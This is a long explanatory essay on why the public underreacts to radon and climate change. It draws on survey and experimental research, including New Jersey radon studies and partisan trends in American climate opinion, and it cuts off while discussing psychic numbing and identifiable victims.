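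Even the repairs could be unreliable. In October 1985 Belanger showed a US senator a Boyertown house where the EPA had cut radon from 7 working levels to about 0.02. He measured 3 working levels, and 15 in the basement. He eventually found that air rushing out of an open bedroom window on the downwind side was pulling soil gas up through the foundation. After he shut it and opened a basement window on the other side, the level halved within an hour.

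The EPA had no authority over the air in private homes. Barnes called radon "a blameless risk" and said the EPA would inform people and leave the decision to them. In 1988 the agency urged nearly every homeowner to test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Test Homes for Radon, EPA Says* (1988), one in three homes tested in a seven-state survey exceeded the action level.

That fraction was a misleading guide to the country as a whole. The EPA later put the share of American homes above 4 pCi/L at about 6 percent. Its recommended screening test was done in the basement with the windows shut to get the highest reading in the house, which exaggerates what people breathe over a year. But the estimate behind radon's high place in the EPA's 1987 ranking has held up. In its 2003 reassessment, the EPA estimated about 21,000 deaths a year, with a range of 8,000 to 45,000.

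### Apathy in New Jersey

*Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon* (Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz, 1987) drew on a 1986 survey of 800 New Jersey residents and found that the most common response was apathy. Officials had expected panic. They set up a telephone hotline and gave fact sheets to callers who asked, but sent nothing directly to residents of the areas they thought most at risk.

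Much of the apathy was optimistic bias, the tendency to think oneself less at risk than others in the same position. The same three researchers surveyed 657 randomly chosen New Jersey homeowners for *Optimistic biases in public perceptions of the risk from radon* (1988). Those who had not tested their homes tended to believe that they were safer than their neighbors', and they interpreted ambiguous clues about radon levels in ways that supported this belief. Fewer than half of the people who knew that radon causes lung cancer would admit that an illness from it would be serious for them.

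Better-informed homeowners were also slow to act. In *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989), Sandman and his colleagues analyzed questionnaires from 141 homeowners whose homes had tested above 4 pCi/L and who had asked the state for a second test. They kept files of newspaper clippings about radon and scored 85 percent on a quiz about it, but by July 1986 only 19 percent had finished or begun repairs. By EPA figures, about 35 percent had first-floor radon levels that posed a greater lung cancer risk than smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, but only 13 percent of the group thought their risk was that high.

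These homeowners mostly lacked a sense of how serious their own readings were. Those with ten times the action level were no more likely to plan repairs than those just above it, and distress was unrelated to the reading. Some people with low levels worried a good deal. In Maine, according to the EPA Journal, as many people with low readings as with high ones had paid for remedies. "Too calm" therefore describes homeowners on average better than it describes individuals.

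Homeowners also had practical reasons to delay. About half of the New Jersey homeowners who were still undecided or planning to act said they did not know which repair would work, and in 1986 few contractors could have told them. Neighbors worried about house prices and avoided people who talked about radon. When the researchers contacted 123 of the same homeowners again in 1988, most had taken some action, and those with higher readings were now more likely to have done so. Clearer official advice and more contractors had probably helped, so the early inaction was partly due to the problem being new.

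### The soil nobody wanted

That same summer, people in northern New Jersey were organizing against radon from a different source. The state had 10,000 cubic yards of soil from the yards of nine homes, contaminated with radium, which decays into radon. The radium came from a factory that had used luminous paint. Officials proposed to mix the soil with clean dirt and leave it at a site near rural Vernon, where they considered the risk insignificant.

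Residents learned of the plan in July and threatened to sit down in front of the trucks. A town and a county across the border in New York sued, and New Jersey dropped the plan just before Thanksgiving (Gavan, 2016, *Warwick Against the Radon Dump successful campaign was 30 years ago*). Sandman explained the difference to a journalist by saying that natural radon "has no villain", whereas the people of Vernon could see who was imposing a risk on them without their consent (Russell, 1988, *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy*).

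The comparison is useful because the gas is the same, but it does not isolate the effect of blame. The protesters feared that radium would get into their drinking water and the water on their farms, which is not how people usually encounter natural radon. Blocking the soil also protected local property at the state's expense, while a homeowner who finds natural radon has to pay for the repair and perhaps tell the next buyer. Financial self-interest alone could therefore have led someone to oppose the soil and leave their own basement untested.

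Experimental evidence also counts against blame as the full explanation. In *High Risk or Low*, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) asked New Jersey homeowners to imagine that their homes contained a given amount of either radon or asbestos. People found the two equally threatening, even though asbestos is an industrial product with manufacturers to blame. Blame may matter more for whether people notice a hazard than for how they judge a test result they already have.

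### Brochures, ladders and videos

The EPA could only persuade, so it paid for unusually careful research on persuasion. Johnson and Fisher (1989), in *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment*, used a New York State survey that had placed radon monitors in about 2,300 homes. With their first readings, most homeowners received either one of four experimental brochures, an EPA booklet, or a one-page fact sheet. Each experimental brochure described the risks in either numbers or words, and either told people what to do or encouraged them to judge for themselves.

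The brochure that used words rather than numbers and encouraged readers to use their own judgment taught people the most facts. The two brochures with numbers brought people's sense of their own risk closest to the technical estimate. The EPA booklet and the brochures that gave instructions did the most to reduce demand for further information. The best choice of brochure therefore depends on whether the communicator wants readers to be accurate or calm.

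Johnson and Fisher also calculated that the New York homeowners perceived a risk about ten times larger than the technical estimate. The calculation depends on many assumptions, but it contrasts with the New Jersey result, where people underestimated their risk. Most of the New York readings were low, while the New Jersey group consisted of people with high ones. Both results would follow if people give much the same moderate estimate whatever their reading, since that estimate would be too high for a small risk and too low for a large one.

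How a risk is presented affects how people react to it, as would be expected if numbers mean little to them. The radon and asbestos experiments by Sandman and colleagues used a risk ladder, a chart with low exposures at the bottom and high ones at the top. People found the same exposure significantly more threatening when it was placed three-quarters of the way up the chart rather than a quarter of the way up. But only one of the two experiments found an effect on their intention to act.

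The largest experiment examined the gap between feeling threatened and acting. In *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, Weinstein, Lyon, Sandman and colleagues (1998) studied homeowners in Columbus, Ohio, where at least 64 percent of homes exceeded the action level. They sent a short introductory video to homeowners who had never tested, and kept those who were then undecided about testing or had decided to do it. A random half received a second video showing that radon was common in local homes. Independently, a random half received a video on how to test, with a form for ordering a $7 kit. The table gives the percentage of the 1,897 participants who had ordered a test nine or ten weeks later.

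| What they received | Undecided at the start | Had already decided to test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither video | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Video on local risk | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| Video on how to test, with order form | 10.1% | 32.5% |
| Both | 18.7% | 35.8% |

The risk video persuaded undecided homeowners but did not lead them to order tests. Of those who saw only that video, 42 percent moved at least as far as deciding to test, compared with 19 percent of those who saw neither video. The order form quadrupled orders among people who had already decided to test.

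The researchers thought that deciding to test and acting on that decision were separate steps with separate obstacles. If so, multiplying the chances of completing each step should predict how many undecided people would order a test after receiving both videos. The prediction was 0.545 × 0.358, or 19.5 percent, and the observed figure was 18.7 percent. The researchers conceded that a sufficiently complicated model without stages might also fit.

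Optimistic bias grew despite the evidence. Viewers learned that 73 percent of local homes had high radon, but on average they put their own chance at 54 percent. The gap between their estimates of their own risk and their neighbors' widened from 4.7 to 8.7 percentage points. Even in the group with the best result in the table, nearly two-thirds of the people who had decided to test, most of them college graduates, did not order a cheap kit when they had the form in their hands. Measuring alarm by stated intentions would have badly overestimated it.

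### Miners and living rooms

The public may have been right to be calm, as Abelson, science adviser to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, argued in *Radon Today* (1991). The EPA based its risk estimates mainly on uranium miners, most of whom smoked and many of whom worked in cramped, unventilated mines full of mineral dust. Estimates of their exposure were partly guesswork, since inspectors measured radon in only four of more than 2,000 mines in 1955. The agency then assumed that risk is proportional to dose and used the miners' risk to estimate the risk from lower doses in homes.

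Abelson argued that if radon killed so many people, states with more radon should have higher lung cancer death rates. The rate averaged 41 per 100,000 in Colorado, North Dakota and Iowa, which had the highest average radon levels in living areas, and 66 in the three states with the lowest levels. He also objected to how the EPA campaigned. A 1989 television spot repeatedly flashed a child's skeleton on the screen to suggest X-rays. Even so, fewer than 5 percent of American homes had been tested by about 1990. The political scientist Leonard Cole extended the criticism in his 1993 book, *Element of Risk*, arguing that radon policy had gone further than the science supported.

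Maps cannot settle the question, however, because smoking causes most lung cancer. If people in low-radon states smoked somewhat more, the difference would hide any effect of radon. Researchers need to know each person's smoking history and the radon level in the homes where that person lived. In 2005 two teams pooled studies of this kind. Sarah Darby and colleagues combined 13 European studies, with 7,148 people who had lung cancer and 14,208 who did not. The risk rose by about 8 percent for every 100 becquerels per cubic meter, or 2.7 pCi/L. A single measurement is a poor guide to decades of exposure, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. After correcting for this, they estimated a rise of 16 percent. Daniel Krewski and colleagues found an uncorrected rise of 11 percent in seven North American studies, though the margin of error just reached zero.

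On the corrected European figure, living at the EPA's action level raises the risk of lung cancer by about a quarter. Abelson's complaint about the evidence available in 1991 was fair, but he was wrong about what better evidence would show. He had cited Canada, whose threshold for repairs was then five times the American one. In 2007 Canada cut its threshold to 200 becquerels per cubic meter, or 5.4 pCi/L.

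The remaining doubt is about low doses. Darby's team still found an effect when they looked only at homes below 200 becquerels. But the average American home has about 1.3 pCi/L, where the predicted increase in risk is around 8 percent, too small for these studies to detect reliably. A National Research Council committee estimated in 1999 that bringing every house below 4 pCi/L would prevent only about a third of radon deaths. If risk rises in proportion to dose even at low levels, the other deaths come from levels at which the EPA does not call for repairs.

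Only about 2,900 of the 21,000 deaths the EPA attributes to radon are among people who never smoked. Darby's team estimated that 100 becquerels per cubic meter raises a lifelong nonsmoker's chance of dying of lung cancer by age 75 from about 0.4 to 0.5 percent, and a smoker's from about 10 to 12 percent. For most nonsmokers radon is a small personal risk, and smokers would gain far more by quitting than by reducing the radon in their homes. The difference between national and personal risk that Allen described in 1987 therefore explains part of the gap between the EPA's concern and the public's. It does not justify putting off repairs, as some New Jersey homeowners with very high readings did.

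Public calm about radon extends beyond the United States and the 1980s. *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*, a study of public attitudes in Spain, describes awareness of radon as still limited, although the gas accounts for 3 to 14 percent of lung cancers, depending on the country. Repairs can still be expensive for homeowners and builders.

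## Climate change since 1988: a gap that became partisan

When Frederick Allen compared the EPA's rankings with opinion polls in 1987, the greenhouse effect was at the bottom of the public's list, and he expected it to rise once people had heard of it. Many Americans heard of it in the summer of 1988. Scientists had studied the problem for much longer, but they were less sure of it then than they are now, and much of the gap between them and the public opened later.

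### What scientists believed

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could rely on predictions that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet. Nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days to answer. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), started from a figure they trusted to within 25 percent: doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap about 4 extra watts of heat per square meter. The planet then warms until it loses that much more heat to space. If $\Delta Q$ is the trapped heat and $\lambda$ is the additional heat lost for each degree of warming, the eventual warming is

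$$\Delta T = \frac{\Delta Q}{\lambda}$$

If nothing changed except temperature, $\lambda$ would be a little under 4 and the warming about 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapor, which also traps heat and so lowers $\lambda$. The group's best estimate was 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way, which implies a $\lambda$ of about 1.3. They searched for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and could not find one.

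They also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades. But carbon dioxide would keep building up in the meantime, so by the time anyone could see the warming, a good deal more would be unavoidable.

James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate institute, brought the warning to the public when he testified to a Senate committee during the heat wave of June 1988. In his statement, printed in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, he made three claims with different degrees of confidence. Hansen (1988) was about 99 percent confident that the recent warming was a real trend rather than a chance fluctuation. He had "a high degree of confidence" that greenhouse gases were the cause. On extreme weather, he claimed only that the odds were changing, and said that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect. By his definition, Washington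 had a hot summer in one year out of three between 1950 and 1980, and he projected that it would have one in 55 to 70 percent of years in the 1990s.

Many people combined these claims. A contributor to a National Academies Press volume complained that they often took the 99 percent to mean that greenhouse gases had caused that summer's drought. Twenty years later Craig (2008), in Columbia University's magazine, still described Hansen as 99 percent certain that pollution was causing droughts. Politicians reacted within weeks, as members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide and George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to rally other countries.

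Hansen was ahead of many of his colleagues. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations had set up to assess the research, published its first report in 1990. In its *Policymakers Summary*, the panel said it was certain that human emissions would warm the Earth, and it predicted about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked. But it thought the warming so far, 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, could be largely natural, and it did not expect to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more.

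Scientists surveyed in 1991 showed the same caution. Gallup questioned 400 members of the two main American societies for meteorology and geophysics, and *Climate Scientists Agree on Warming, Disagree on Dangers* (Lichter 2008) compared their answers with those of 489 members surveyed in 2007. In 1991 only 60 percent thought average temperatures had risen, and 41 percent thought the evidence substantiated human-induced warming. By 2007 these figures had risen to 97 and 74 percent.

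Stewart, Mumpower and Reagan-Cirincione (1992), in *Scientists' Agreement and Disagreement about Global Climate Change*, asked subscribers to a computer network for ocean and atmospheric scientists how likely the IPCC's predicted range was to be right. The average answer was 59 percent. Fifty respondents gave a lower best estimate than the IPCC's, and eight gave a higher one. Yet 75 percent rejected uncertainty as a reason for delay, so they agreed more about what to do than about how much warming to expect. The researchers stressed that the sample was small and self-selected, with 118 replies from more than 4,000 subscribers.

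The IPCC's conclusions became firmer as the evidence accumulated. Its 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* found "a discernible human influence on global climate". Oreskes's *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* reports that the panel thought in 2001 that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, and changed this to "very likely" in 2007. In 2023 the IPCC called human responsibility unequivocal.

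It is therefore hard to show that experts were more alarmed than the public around 1990. In March of that year, nearly half of Americans called climate change very serious, while fewer than half of the specialists thought the evidence had established a human cause. These are different questions, so the figures do not prove that the public was more alarmed. But they are consistent with scientists becoming much more certain over the next two decades while the average American's view barely changed.

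### American opinion since 1989

*Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming* (Nisbet and Myers, 2007) compiles trends from more than 70 surveys. In 1986, 39 percent of Americans had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. By September 1988, after the heat wave and Hansen's testimony, 58 percent had.

Awareness kept rising, but concern went up and down. In Gallup's annual series, 35 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about the greenhouse effect or global warming in 1989, 40 percent in 2000, 26 percent in 2004 and 41 percent in 2007. The figure fell to 25 percent in 2011, after the financial crisis, and peaked at 46 percent in 2020. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026) reports 44 percent in March 2026.

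Allen was right that people would worry more once they had heard of the problem, but he did not foresee that they would divide by party. In 2001 majorities of Democrats (72 percent), independents (59 percent) and Republicans (52 percent) told Gallup that pollution from human activities was causing the warming. In 2026 the figures were 90, 65 and 28 percent. The share of Democrats who worry a great deal rose from an average of 49 percent between 2009 and 2016 to 69 percent since then. The Republican average fell from 15 to 11 percent over the same periods, and this year's share was a record low of 6 percent.

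These changes nearly cancel out in the national figures. About 60 percent of Americans blamed human activities in 2001, judging from the party figures, and 64 percent do now. People changing their minds may not explain all of the divergence, since Gallup questions a new sample every year and some people who doubted the science may have become Republicans for other reasons.

The partisan divide is also less firm on climate policy than on beliefs about climate change. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on 3,524 adults, found that 54 percent of Republicans supported American participation in international climate efforts. Among Republicans under 30, 48 percent said the federal government was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over.

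### Cause, consensus and concern

The most cited comparison of scientists with the public dates from 2014, when the Pew Research Center surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's largest general scientific society. *Elaborating on the Views of AAAS Scientists, Issue by Issue* (2015) compares their answers with those of ordinary adults. The table adds Pew's figures for 2026, in which each party includes independents who lean toward it.

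| | AAAS members, 2014 | US adults, 2014–15 | US adults, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is mostly due to human activity | 87% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 21% |
| A "very serious" problem (2014–15) or "very big" problem (2026) | 77% | 46% | 39% | 63% | 14% |

In 2026, the share of Democrats who attributed climate change to human activity was 12 percentage points below the share of scientists who did so in 2014. Among Republicans, it was 66 points below. "The public" is therefore a poor description of who disagrees with the scientists, because the gap is much larger among Republicans than among Democrats.

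The size of the gap also depends on the answers that pollsters offer, because some people who appear to deny climate change in one survey would say they are unsure in another. Pew lets people say they are not sure, and 17 percent did so in 2026. Among the rest, 59 percent blamed human activity, which is much closer to Gallup's 64 percent. Stanford University's *American Public Opinion on Global Warming* stresses that strikingly large majorities have agreed about warming for twenty years.

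AAAS members work in every branch of science, but the Earth scientists among them gave much the same answers as the membership overall. Eighty-nine percent of them blamed human activity for climate change, as did 93 percent of those with doctorates and full-time jobs. Seventy-seven percent of Earth scientists called climate change very serious, the same share as among all members. On other subjects, the survey found the usual gap, with the public more worried than scientists. Eighty-eight percent of members thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, while 57 percent of the public thought it unsafe, and members were 20 points more likely than the public to favor building nuclear power plants. A general tendency toward alarm or calm therefore cannot explain why the public was less worried than scientists about climate change.

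People also underestimate how far scientists agree. John Cook and colleagues rated the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers for a 2013 study. About a third took a position on the cause of the warming, and 97 percent of those attributed it to humans. Mark Lynas and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 with a random sample of 3,000 papers published since 2012 and found only four that were skeptical. Counting papers is an indirect way to measure scientists' views, because an author who takes the human cause for granted may never mention it. But surveys of climate scientists themselves have put agreement between 90 and 100 percent.

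*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, found that 54 percent of Americans knew that most scientists think global warming is happening, while 25 percent believed there was a lot of disagreement. The question did not mention the cause of warming. In six European countries, the public's average estimate of the level of scientific agreement ranged from 65 percent in Britain to 71 percent in Ireland.

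Scientists agree less about the danger of climate change than about its cause. In the 2007 survey that Lichter describes, 41 percent expected it to pose a very great danger within 50 to 100 years, and another 44 percent expected a moderate one. Scientists have probably become more worried since then, as 88 percent of IPCC authors in a later survey called climate change a crisis. The 97 percent consensus is that humans are causing climate change, and someone can accept that while being only fairly worried.

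Concern about climate change is widespread but mild. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 66 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried, but only 29 percent were very worried, and 69 percent rarely or never discussed the subject with family and friends. The share who hear about global warming in the media at least once a month has fallen from a peak of 57 percent in 2021 and 2022 to 39 percent. According to UPI (2026), Gallup found that slightly more Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers (46 percent) than about climate change, and more still about polluted lakes and rivers (50 percent).

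Some people who worry about climate change misunderstand its cause. Ann Bostrom and colleagues interviewed people in Pittsburgh in the early 1990s and found that educated people often confused the greenhouse effect with the ozone hole. The mistake is understandable, because CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, also trap heat. But people who think the ozone hole lets heat in may assume that giving up spray cans has mostly solved the problem, and may not connect climate change with driving or heating a house.

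Outside the United States, support for action is broader. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports on the Global Climate Change Survey, which covered nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries that hold 92 percent of the world's population. Eighty-nine percent wanted more political action, and 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. When respondents guessed how many of their compatriots would give that much, the average guess was 43 percent. According to Our World in Data, people guessed too low in every country surveyed.

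The economists who ran the survey treat the low guesses as a misperception that holds back cooperation, which is plausible if people contribute only when they expect others to. But nobody in the survey had to pay anything, and the low guesses may predict what people would pay better than their own answers do. In the Ohio radon experiment, too, most people who had decided to test did not order a kit. In *Why the global backing for climate action is ‘underestimated’*, an interview carried by Eco-Business, the economists warned against treating support in the survey as support for a specific policy such as a carbon tax.

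### Organized doubt

One explanation for the American gap is that fossil fuel interests worked to create it. Oil and coal companies, trade associations and sympathetic think tanks spent years telling Americans that the science was unsettled. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the warming projections that scientists at Exxon, the largest of these companies, had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. The projections implied an average of 0.2°C of warming per decade, and 63 to 83 percent of them were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. Over the same period, the company emphasized in executives' statements and newspaper advertisements how uncertain such projections were.

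Independent scientists' projections have also held up. In *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections portrayed the recently observed warming*, Carvalho, Rafael and colleagues (2022) found that the models behind three IPCC reports had projected slightly less warming than has occurred. Some of the public still wrongly believes that climate scientists exaggerated the warming.

Supran's study is strong evidence about what Exxon knew, but it did not measure how the advertisements affected readers. A 2017 experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues comes closer to measuring such an effect. Americans who learned that 97 percent of climate scientists agree raised their estimates of the consensus by about 20 points. Estimates hardly changed among those who also read a petition supposedly signed by thousands of dissenting scientists. So a single piece of misinformation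 can cancel the effect of an accurate message, at least for a few minutes.

Comparisons between countries are also consistent with organized doubt as an explanation. The environmental scientist Meadows wrote in a newspaper column that, by the time of the first IPCC report, the greenhouse effect had become politicized only in the United States. A British climatologist told her that a few extreme viewpoints were getting the most attention there. But organized doubt does not explain the timing of later changes very well, because the campaigns were already under way in 2000 and 2007, when concern was high. The campaigns also reached Democrats, who became more worried, so a full explanation has to account for why the same advertisements persuaded only one party.

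### Politicians and group loyalty

In a 2012 study, Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 and tested what rose and fell with it. The largest influences were political cues, measured by what Democrats in Congress said about the issue and how Republicans voted on environmental bills. The economy also mattered. Extreme weather had no detectable effect on the national index, and the publication of scientific findings had very little. Press coverage affected concern too, but the amount of coverage depended largely on politicians and the economy.

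Rising unemployment and the parties' fight over a bill to cap emissions plausibly explain why public concern fell after 2007. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who called global warming very serious dropped from 47 percent in 2009 to 32 percent in 2010, and no scientific finding of those months could justify such a change. Nisbet, a communication researcher, argued similarly in 2011 that people who blamed the denial movement for public opinion were overlooking the economy and the partisan cue Al Gore sent by leading the cause. Even Republicans who knew little about the atmosphere could recognize that cue.

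The study covers nine years, or 36 quarters, which is a small sample for separating so many influences. Politicians also read polls, so some of the measured effect may come from voters influencing Congress. The study explains changes in the national average better than why the parties moved apart.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a reason for that. A person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect how friends and neighbors treat them. People therefore have an incentive to judge the evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their group, and the best reasoners should be best at doing this. Researchers call this identity-protective reasoning.

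For a study published in 2012, Kahan and colleagues tested 1,540 American adults on scientific knowledge and numeracy and asked them to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Overall, people with higher scores were very slightly less worried, whereas they should have been more worried if ignorance caused the lack of concern. Higher scores went with somewhat more concern among people with egalitarian and communitarian values but less among those with hierarchical and individualist values, so the gap between the two groups was widest among the highest scorers.

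Pew Research Center's *The Politics of Climate* (2016) found only a limited link between scientific knowledge and beliefs about the climate. In 2026, according to Pew's Kennedy and Pula, better-educated Democrats were more likely than other Democrats to blame human activity for climate change, but education made no difference among Republicans.

A simpler process would produce the same pattern, so none of this proves that people are protecting their identities. Someone who trusts conservative commentators more than climate scientists will probably become more skeptical the more they read, even with no wish to please their neighbors. The two processes are hard to tell apart with a single survey, but they call for different remedies. Better information about what experts think would probably sway someone who sincerely trusts the wrong sources, while someone defending a group would probably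 resist it. The gap between the parties in their trust in scientists was also far wider than before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to a January 2026 Pew report described by The Spokesman-Review.

### Telling people about the consensus

The largest test of whether better information helps is an experiment by Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They randomly assigned 10,527 people to read an unrelated message, a message that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, or a longer version adding that 88 percent agree it is a crisis. They report the effects as $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers:

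$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{message}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

The short message clearly changed what people thought scientists believed ($d$ = 0.47). A randomly chosen reader of the message would give a higher estimate of the consensus than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect. People's own beliefs about climate change moved much less ($d$ between 0.06 and 0.10). The effect on worry was 0.05, with a margin of error that included zero, so the reader would be more worried than the control group member about 51 percent of the time. Neither the message nor belief in the consensus directly increased support for public action. Including the sentence about a crisis had no additional effect.

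These results count against the strongest form of Kahan's theory. The messages corrected the estimates of right-leaning people, and of people with little trust in climate scientists, more than those of others, because these groups started further from the truth. No group, on average, moved away from the evidence. But a weaker form of the theory could still be true, since conservatives have little reason to resist learning what scientists think if it does not require them to change sides.

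Većkalov and colleagues corrected much of their participants' misperception of the scientific consensus but hardly changed how worried they were. This counts against the idea that the public is calm because it does not know about the consensus. The participants read only one message on a screen, though, and years of repetition might do more. They were also volunteers recruited online, 68 percent of them with degrees and 82 percent living in cities, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the message would affect people who avoid such surveys.

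Political cues fit the American record best of these explanations, because they account for both the fall in concern around 2010 and the growing distance between the parties. Organized efforts to spread doubt probably contributed by giving politicians arguments to use and their voters a reason to agree. Some people don't know that scientists agree, which is easy to correct, but this looks more like a result of the division than its cause. None of the three explains why even people who accept the science seldom treat climate change as urgent, which may have more to do with its slowness and apparent distance.

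### People more alarmed than the science

Some people are more alarmed about climate change than scientists are. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. *Hope and Fear*, a later study of Californian adolescents, cites their findings that 59 percent were very or extremely worried about climate change and 75 percent found the future frightening. Both that study and *How children make sense of climate change* report that 56 percent of those surveyed agreed that "humanity is doomed".

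The IPCC's reports describe deadly heat, rising seas, failed harvests and the loss of many species, with harm increasing with every fraction of a degree of warming, but they do not project the end of humanity. This is partly because few people have studied the question. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had neglected the most extreme outcomes, including extinction. That neglect justifies more research, but it isn't evidence that such outcomes are more likely than not.

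Some of the 56 percent probably didn't mean "doomed" literally. They were agreeing with one of a list of short, emotional statements, and some people would use the word to mean that life will get much worse. YouGov (2026) found that nearly half of Americans expect catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetimes, but this answer is also ambiguous, since a catastrophe could be a flooded city or a collapsed civilization.

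Some of the despair may also be about governments more than the atmosphere. Hickman's respondents were more likely to feel betrayed by their governments' response than reassured by it. In the United States, the share of Democrats who expect the world to do too little to avoid the worst effects rose from 51 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2026, as the Trump administration withdrew from international climate agreements and weakened limits on emissions. Physicists have no special authority to judge whether this pessimism about political action is excessive.

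## Why slow, statistical hazards fail to alarm people

Most Americans who accept that humans are warming the planet are not very worried about it, and many New Jersey homeowners who knew they had a radon problem were slow to fix it. Party loyalty cannot explain the radon case, and ignorance explains neither very well. But the two hazards are alike in that most of their victims can be counted only statistically. A doctor cannot tell whether radon caused a particular lung cancer, and nobody can say which deaths in a heat wave would have happened without greenhouse gas emissions.

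Since the 1980s, researchers have offered at least six explanations for why slow, statistical hazards fail to alarm people. The explanations overlap, and some have held up much better than others when tested.

### Learning from experience and from description

Weber (2006) argued in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* that people worry far more reliably about risks they have experienced than about risks they have only read about. Weber also argued that people seldom take precautions against things that do not worry them.

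Experience is a poor guide to rare events, however. Suppose a hazard has a 1 percent chance of harming a person in any year, independently of other years. The chance of getting through 20 years unharmed is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

So about 82 percent of people would have no experience of the harm after 20 years, and about 60 percent would have none after 50. Their experience suggests that the risk is zero, which may contribute to the optimistic bias that radon researchers found in New Jersey. The other 18 percent would have experienced the harm in at least one of the first 20 years, which suggests an annual risk of 5 percent or more. The average of these impressions is correct, but most people's are too low.

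People can learn how likely some hazards are by talking to their neighbors. House fires strike households separately, so if each household had a 1 percent chance of a fire each year, a town of 1,000 households would see about ten fires a year, and everyone would hear about them. A pandemic strikes everyone at once, so if one person has had 20 quiet years, the neighbors have too, and their experience adds no new information.

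Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, had 100 students in Israel choose between several pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, each linked to an unknown gamble, and could click them to sample the results for as long as they liked before choosing one to play for money. In the problem most like a hazard, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Only 36 percent of the students who had read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who had sampled.

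The students stopped sampling early, typically after about seven clicks on each button. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also had more influence. Across all the problems, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of choices, while the first half predicted 59 percent. People who learn about hazards this way are therefore likely to be too calm most of the time and too frightened just after a disaster.

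Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that the students might have weighed what they saw sensibly but seen too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that this sampling error is only part of the explanation. Either way, someone who has lived through 20 quiet years ends up too calm. The dispute matters more for the remedy, because telling people the true odds should correct for a small sample but might not overcome a habit of discounting whatever has not happened lately.

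The students who read the odds are a problem for this account because they acted as if the rare loss was more likely than it was. Most people likewise know about radon and climate change only from reading or hearing about them, so they should worry too much, not too little. Weber suggests that a described risk frightens people only if it has the qualities that make a risk seem dreaded and unknown, which climate change mostly lacks. People picture a gradual shift in familiar weather, which they understand and could escape by moving north. Delay also matters. In an experiment on climate choices by Dutt and Gonzalez, people who read descriptions took more risks when the consequences came later or cost little, but neither timing nor cost affected people who learned from experience.

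Experience can make experts less alarmed. Weber gives the example of vaccination, where doctors who have seen thousands of uneventful injections worry less about side effects than parents who have read the statistics. Experts are usually less worried than the public. She argues that climate change reverses this pattern because climate scientists have seen changes in places like the Arctic for themselves, have better information, and are trained to take statistics seriously. The training is probably the most important of these, since a scientist can spend a career on climate models without watching a glacier retreat.

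### Large numbers and missing villains

Paul Slovic, one of the Oregon psychologists who mapped dread, later argued that feelings do not keep up with the number of victims, which he called psychic numbing. One simple way to write this is to let the felt badness of $N$ deaths be

$$v(N) = N^{\beta}, \quad 0 < \beta < 1$$

If concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths, 10,000 deaths feel only ten times as bad as 100. In a 1997 experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than the same number in a camp of 250,000.

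People may also respond weakly to victims they cannot identify, and radon's victims stay unidentified even after they die. In 2003 Deborah Small and George Loewenstein let participants share money with someone who had lost theirs. Participants gave more when a draw had already picked the recipient than when the draw was still to come, although they never learned who the recipient was.

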